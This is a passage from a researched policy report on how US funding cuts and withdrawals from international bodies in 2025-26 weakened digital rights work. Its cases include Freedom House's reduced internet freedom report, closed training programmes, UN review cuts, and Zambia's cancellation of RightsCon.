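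Organisations working on AI safety and biosecurity face a different danger, because one foundation's change of strategy could affect many of them at once. Something similar happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its Future Fund, a major donor to both fields, ended with it. IFES's question about sources of income would not reveal this risk, because it put all private foundations in a single category, so an organisation with grants from ten foundations would give the same answer as one that relied on a single foundation.

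## What stopped when money or political support was withdrawn

The 2025 surveys covered how much money organisations had lost, but rarely what it had paid for. Individual cases are better evidence of what stopped. In some, a government left or closed a forum, and a grant would have made no difference.

### A report that lost half its budget

Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, publishes Freedom on the Net, a yearly report that scores countries from 0 to 100 on how freely people can use the internet. The scores are based on 21 questions about access, censorship and users' rights, including surveillance. An advocacy group or a small foreign ministry can cite them without doing the research itself. Freedom House says that technology companies have cited the report when refusing to sell products to authoritarian governments, and that democratic governments have used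 it in drafting laws, but it does not name the companies or governments.

Before the cuts, Freedom House worked with more than 95 independent researchers on 72 countries. According to its *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, an outside researcher or organisation wrote a full report on each country and proposed its scores. These contributors then met by region to challenge one another's scores, and staff made a final check for consistency.

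On 4 March 2025 the US State Department terminated a grant that had covered half the yearly budget of Freedom House's internet freedom report. Freedom House ended its long-standing contracts with researchers, according to *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2025). That year's edition still covered all 72 countries, but staff did the research and scoring themselves. They asked outside experts to check the scores for most countries and wrote short summaries instead of full reports. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025) lists 17 people and three organisations as independent experts, plus others from four countries who wished to remain anonymous. That is perhaps a quarter of the earlier number of outside researchers.

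The loss became more visible in October 2026, when Vesteinsson (2026) announced in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* that Freedom House had "paused coverage of 34 countries", leaving 38. The announcement includes a request for donations but no explanation for the pause. In *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) link the reduced coverage to the loss of American funding. They are very probably right, since Vesteinsson had said a year earlier that Freedom House was still working out how to continue the research after the cuts.

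Freedom House dropped nearly half the countries it covered, but they had a much smaller share of the world's internet users. The 72 countries in the 2025 edition had 89 percent of users, according to heise online's *Internet freedom in free fall*. Vesteinsson said at the launch that the remaining 38 have about 71 percent, as recorded in Hendrix (2026), *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*. The dropped countries averaged about 0.5 percent of the world's users each, compared with about 1.9 percent for those kept. This was a sensible way to save money, but other researchers are least likely to fill the gap in small countries.

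The change also makes it harder to compare years. Internet freedom declined in 27 of 72 countries (38 percent) in the 2025 edition and in 16 of 38 (42 percent) in the 2026 edition. The higher share doesn't show that declines became more common, because Freedom House chose the 38 to represent a range of regions, governments and types of control. Iceland had the highest score in 2025 and Estonia in 2026. A reader can't tell from the headline findings alone whether Iceland's score fell or Freedom House stopped scoring it.

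Staff in Washington can answer some of the 21 questions better than others. They can detect internet shutdowns from abroad, but one question is about whether journalists and ordinary users censor themselves. People who are afraid to write something online may not want to explain why to a stranger, so a researcher they already know can find out much more easily.

Freedom House's other publications fared differently:

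| Publication | What it lost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom on the Net | Half its yearly budget | Shorter country reports in 2025, and 34 fewer countries in 2026 |
| Nations in Transit, on democracy in Europe and Eurasia | All its project funding | Freedom House stopped producing it after 30 years |
| China Dissent Monitor | Its US funding | Offline for several months, until private donors paid for a relaunch in June 2025 |
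| Freedom in the World | No grant, but some general funds and shared staff | Many abridged country reports in the 2025 edition |

Government funding cuts harmed Freedom in the World even though it had never received government money. Freedom House needed its general funds to cover other costs, and some of the people it laid off had worked on several projects.

Losing evidence can affect national court cases as well as diplomacy. Freedom House describes a lawsuit in Kenya that cited the work of groups tracking internet censorship. The judge ordered telecoms companies to keep the internet and social media available while the case continued. Few international forums can issue such an order, so the most immediate harm from losing this kind of evidence may be domestic.

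### Local groups and the people who trained them

Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, used American money to run Greater Internet Freedom, a programme that helped groups around the world with digital security. Its successor, the Civic Defenders Initiative, closed after the cuts. Brittany Piovesan, who lost her job there, told Jahangir that Greater Internet Freedom was probably the largest effort of its kind, and that in some countries digital security work had effectively begun with it. Piovesan was obviously attached to the programme, and her account doesn't include how many local groups continued without it.

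The closure probably affects spyware investigations too. A person who receives a warning from Apple needs to know whom to ask for help and trust them enough to hand over the phone. In a country with no local group like Serbia's SHARE Foundation, the phone may never reach Citizen Lab for examination.

American support for tools that evade censorship also shrank. A former official told The Guardian (2026) that the US government's Internet Freedom programme had been "effectively gutted" and had issued no grants that year. The newspaper spoke to ten people who knew the programme, six of them grantees. The programme mainly helped people get round censorship, so it matters to international talks only indirectly, because people who can't get online can't answer a UN consultation or send a file to a laboratory.

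*Every Autocrat's Dream*, a Human Rights Watch paper, collects cases from 16 countries on digital security and media freedom, discrimination and violence, and justice. In the weeks and months after the cuts, groups halted investigations into abuses, ended support for victims, or closed. The countries include El Salvador and Thailand, where Citizen Lab, with help from local groups, had found Pegasus spyware on the phones of journalists and activists.

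Human Rights Watch chose its cases to illustrate harm, so they can't show how common the harm was, and they don't cover what happened once groups had time to look for other money. The organisation accepts no government funding, though it campaigns for Congress to restore human rights aid. It acknowledges "valid criticisms" of foreign aid and says no government is obliged to provide it. It objects mainly to how fast the administration acted. A year's notice would have let investigators finish cases or hand over their files, even if the total cut had been the same.

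Usama Khilji of Bolo Bhi, a Pakistani digital rights group, told Jahangir that organisations had responded to the sudden cuts by laying off staff in poorer countries without notice, while labour law protected their colleagues in the United States. If he is right, organisations often lost the staff with local contacts first.

### A sponsor leaves the room

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international organisations. They included the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build up their cybersecurity. They also included the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe advisory body that has pressed for stricter rules on spyware. The United States notified Switzerland, the Freedom Online Coalition's chair that year, in a letter of 10 February.

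For civil society, the coalition's main value was its advisory network. *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation* (Linzer and Bhatia, 2026) explains that during the UN cybercrime talks the network let outside experts argue directly with government representatives, which might not have been possible elsewhere. Coalition members also used the network to encourage the United States to fight for stronger human rights safeguards. Linzer and Bhatia work for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which criticised the treaty throughout. They don't identify any wording that came from the network.

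That access is less useful without the United States, because outsiders particularly wanted to reach the American delegation. Organisations in Washington can still lobby the US government, but a group in Nairobi or Santiago has fewer ways to reach it, which will matter when governments negotiate the cybercrime convention's protocol. The network can still advise Canada, which led the proposal for the treaty's strongest human rights paragraph.

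Komaitis (2026), in *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom*, expects the coalition to survive because it has more than 40 members, a permanent support unit and a rotating chair. He thinks it could become more representative once it depends less on American politics. But its statements have no legal force, and he argues that they had carried more weight because one signatory could back them up in trade and security talks.

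The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise has over 260 members and partners, including more than 60 governments as well as companies, universities and civil society groups. The United States helped found it, sat on its steering committee, and paid for projects in the Western Balkans, the Pacific and Southeast Asia. It also helped fund the Women in Cyber programme, which brought more women into UN negotiations on cybersecurity and trained diplomats, many from countries with small delegations. Civil society groups also benefit from such training because they depend on delegates who understand their proposals.

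Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* predicted that the exit would have a "crippling effect" on the organisations' work. The article's author, a former president of the Global Forum, wrote it within weeks of the order. The coalition, at least, was still active that spring, when it condemned Zambia's decision to halt a large digital rights conference.

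### The American reasons, and what remained

The Trump administration justified withdrawing from all 66 organisations with a single list of faults. It called them, among other things, "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, poorly run", or captured by interests opposed to American ones, and said progressive or globalist ideology had driven many of them. It didn't say which fault applied to which organisation, so the criticism is hard to test against either of the two technology bodies.

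Some of the reasoning is defensible. International cybersecurity bodies overlap, and a government that wants to help an ally protect its networks can do so directly, choosing the recipient and ceasing to pay if the work is poor. The Just Security article replies that the Global Forum existed partly to prevent duplication, and that the Freedom Online Coalition opposed internet censorship, which the administration says it opposes too. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the two bodies were well run.

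Jovan Kurbalija, who heads the training organisation Diplo, thinks the withdrawals did little damage to technology governance as a whole. Digital Watch's *US exit from global bodies leaves digital governance mostly intact*, which summarises his analysis, reports that the United States still supports the ITU and technical standards bodies. In his view, the administration stays in forums where cooperation helps American companies and security, and leaves those concerned with rights or development. His view gained support in November 2026, when the United States endorsed the Pall Mall guidelines for the spyware industry ten months after announcing its exit from the coalition.

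Kurbalija, who is assessing the system that governments and companies use to run the internet, describes the coalition and the Global Forum as having limited institutional power. By that measure, their loss is small. But the forums with the least power over governments often give civil society the most regular access, so an advocacy group could lose one of its best channels while telephone networks and satellites kept working normally.

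### Fewer staff and fewer reviews at the UN

Budget cuts have reduced the UN's capacity to hear from outsiders. In December 2025 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that his office was in "survival mode". It had received about $90 million less than it needed that year and had lost around 300 jobs. Expert committees had reviewed 103 countries' compliance with human rights treaties, down from 145 in 2024.

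Before a UN committee questions a government in one of these reviews, advocacy groups can send the committee their own reports. The committee that monitors civil and political rights often asks about surveillance. With 42 fewer reviews, groups had that many fewer occasions to put questions to governments through a UN body. A postponed review may still take place, but a report on spyware written for 2025 will need updating.

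Türk's totals don't show how much of the office's work on AI and surveillance survived. AI remained a priority for him, and he was still calling for limits on it in September 2026, but a speech needs far fewer staff than an investigation. Advocacy groups had wanted the office to have a defined role in the UN's new AI bodies. Even if governments had agreed, fewer staff would have made that role harder to perform.

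The American withdrawals could also make access harder. Digital Watch lists UN DESA, the UN's department for economic and social affairs, among the bodies that might lose resources and momentum. The department handles applications for consultative status, and losing staff would probably make that already slow procedure slower, though this has not yet been recorded.

### The conference that Zambia halted

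RightsCon is a yearly conference where digital rights groups meet officials, companies and one another. Its organiser, Access Now, planned to hold the 2026 conference in Lusaka from 5 to 8 May. It expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online, from over 150 countries, for more than 500 sessions. Groups use RightsCon to plan joint positions and meet officials they can't easily reach elsewhere, though the 2026 conference would not have produced any international rules.

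Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) describes how plans for a conference in Zambia collapsed. The organisers had visited the country repeatedly since 2024 and signed an agreement with its technology ministry. On 26 April 2026 the government endorsed the conference in a press release. The next day the ministry telephoned to say that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because Taiwanese participants planned to attend. Immigration officers began telling arriving participants that the event would not take place, and on the evening of 28 April state media announced a postponement.

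Access Now received its first official letter over WhatsApp on 29 April. The ministry wanted more information about the topics of discussion, to ensure "full alignment with Zambia's national values". Several people told the organisers informally that this meant they would have to moderate certain topics and exclude some groups, including the Taiwanese, even from taking part online. Access Now refused and cancelled the whole conference.

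Heard reports in *Censored in Lusaka* that Zambia has not confirmed any foreign influence. The evidence for Chinese pressure is therefore mainly Access Now's account of the telephone call and the informal messages that followed. That account is detailed and fits the sudden change after two years of planning. RightsCon's 2025 meeting in Taipei would also have drawn Beijing's attention. But the Zambian government was three months away from an election and may have had its own reasons to avoid a gathering of activists and journalists, with or without Chinese pressure.

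More money would not have saved the conference. Moving it online at the last minute would not have worked either, because the reported conditions also applied to online participants. Access Now had already paid for preparations and participants had bought flights, and neither could recover all of the money.

UNESCO still held a smaller version of its World Press Freedom Day event in Lusaka, and other meetings planned around RightsCon went ahead, although some organisers withdrew in solidarity. Access Now told Heard that UNESCO had a duty to its own community. Because its members are governments, a UN agency can't easily refuse a host's conditions. An advocacy group can refuse them but has no power to keep the venue open.

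Access Now had picked Lusaka to keep its 2023 promise to bring the conference back to Africa. About 1,400 people answered its survey on what to do next, the most responses it had ever received. The organisation can find another host, but a conference of this size takes more than a year to plan. It may also choose countries more cautiously, which would favour rich democracies and make travel harder for African participants.

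### One donor too many people relied on

The American cuts did so much damage partly because so many groups depended on American money. A European digital rights expert told The Guardian they wished a single US programme were not "such a linchpin". Khilji made a similar point to Jahangir, arguing that groups could no longer rely on money tied to American foreign policy and that the existing system made them spend too much effort reporting to donors. The chair of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital rights groups, wrote in its *Annual report 2025* that the year had shown "how exposed we are to outside shifts".

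Freedom House's publications give some support to the view that having several donors reduces risk. Freedom on the Net had other donors for half its budget and survived in a smaller form, while Nations in Transit lost all its funding and stopped. But spreading the risk works best when donors make decisions independently. AJWS, an American foundation that supports human rights groups abroad, reports that other governments and many private foundations were cutting their funding at the same time. ARTICLE 19's *International Impact Report 2025* also describes cuts by other governments, though it calls the American cuts particularly devastating for organisations that defend free expression.

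It is also unclear where else the groups could have found funding. No other government spent comparable sums on internet freedom, and a small organisation in an authoritarian country can't raise much from members. Refusing American grants in 2015 to avoid a crisis in 2025 would have meant doing less work for ten years. Building up reserves would have been a more realistic precaution, but many grants don't allow it.

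### Who has replaced the money

New donors have so far replaced only part of the lost funding. The European AI & Society Fund raised €10 million from its 18 funders in 18 months, and has awarded €13.6 million in 27 countries since 2020. Jahangir thought digital rights groups had probably lost hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures are only roughly comparable, but the fund is clearly too small to replace that loss. It also supports organisations working on AI in Europe, so it does not help people elsewhere, such as digital security trainers in Dhaka.

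Pooling still has advantages. The fund can probably continue if one of its 18 funders leaves, and a grantee writes one application instead of several. But the same staff decide for all the funders, so a group whose ideas the staff dislike may lose 18 possible donors at once.

Foundations have promised much more money for work on AI. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a programme with $500 million to spend over five years. In the same month the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and to technical work on AI risks. If a group used the OpenAI Foundation's money to campaign for strict rules on frontier AI, those rules could reduce the value of its donor's assets.

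Philanthropy for AI safety and biosecurity can't readily replace human rights aid, even when there is more of it. Its donors choose problems they consider neglected or unusually dangerous, such as engineered pandemics, so a group that documents police spyware would have to describe its work very differently to qualify. AI safety and biosecurity also depend heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving.

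Companies are another possible source of funding. Ben Grazda, an independent digital rights advocate, told Jahangir that technology firms should fund the groups protecting the people most at risk on their platforms. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute warned in the same article that such money could lead to the "capture" of civil society, because groups with few other funders find it harder to resist a donor. Others feared that companies would lose interest in civil society altogether and spend more on lobbying. Both could happen if companies fund fewer groups and pick the friendlier ones.

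Freedom on the Net shows how hard this risk is to judge from outside. The donors to the 2025 edition included Google, which develops frontier AI, and Proton, which sells a virtual private network (VPN), a service that can help people evade censorship. The report's 2026 recommendations included opposing laws that would make VPN providers record what their users do, and a manager from Proton's VPN business spoke at the launch. Freedom House would very likely have made that recommendation anyway, because such records could expose dissidents. It says donors have no influence over its publications, and Google was already a donor before the cuts. Even so, a government that dislikes its score can now cite these donors as a reason to dismiss it.

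Freedom House pays for all its research on the United States with private American donations, so that no government funds the assessment of its own conduct or a rival's. It could apply a similar safeguard to companies by keeping Google's money out of any research on AI. Small organisations would find this harder because they may have only one researcher and one grant.

Existing donors sometimes replace the lost money. The Dutch foreign ministry, a Dutch lottery, Google, the Internet Society and the New York Community Trust all supported Freedom on the Net both before and after the American grant ended. Vesteinsson told Iyer and Hendrix that some donors had maintained or increased their support. Relying on existing donors is quicker than finding new ones, but it makes the project more dependent on those who remain. Phet Sayo of EngageMedia told Jahangir that some groups were considering Chinese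 funding to survive, which would replace one government's priorities with another's.

### What money can restore

Renewed funding can restore some activities within months. The China Dissent Monitor came back online in June 2025, soon after individual donors began supporting it. With a travel grant, someone can attend meetings again as soon as they have a visa, and a laboratory can buy new equipment. Political support can also return quickly, at least formally. The Freedom Online Coalition has said it remains open to the United States, so a later administration could rejoin without negotiating a new organisation.

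Rebuilding a network of people takes longer. Freedom House had trained outside authors to apply nearly 100 detailed sub-questions consistently across 72 countries. Some of these authors will have taken other jobs, and those in repressive countries may hesitate to resume risky work for an organisation that might lose its funding again. Its 2025 acknowledgements thank six former staff for their work on the research and list six current staff on the project, not counting editors and reviewers. The former staff may not all have left because of the cuts, but any replacements will need time to learn the method.

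Some groups may keep avoiding sensitive subjects after the funding shortage ends. Sayo told Jahangir that EngageMedia had considered deleting social media posts critical of President Trump. Sayo also feared that groups would stop using words such as "human rights" in their grant applications. If a group drops a subject to please donors and hires different people, it won't automatically return to that subject when it gets a new grant.

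Gaps in records are the hardest losses to repair. If Freedom House paid researchers in 2028 to score the 34 missing countries for 2026, they could reconstruct shutdowns and new laws from public sources, but not much of what people were afraid to say. Forensic evidence disappears even faster. If nobody examined a phone in 2025, a laboratory may find nothing on it two years later, even with a larger budget.
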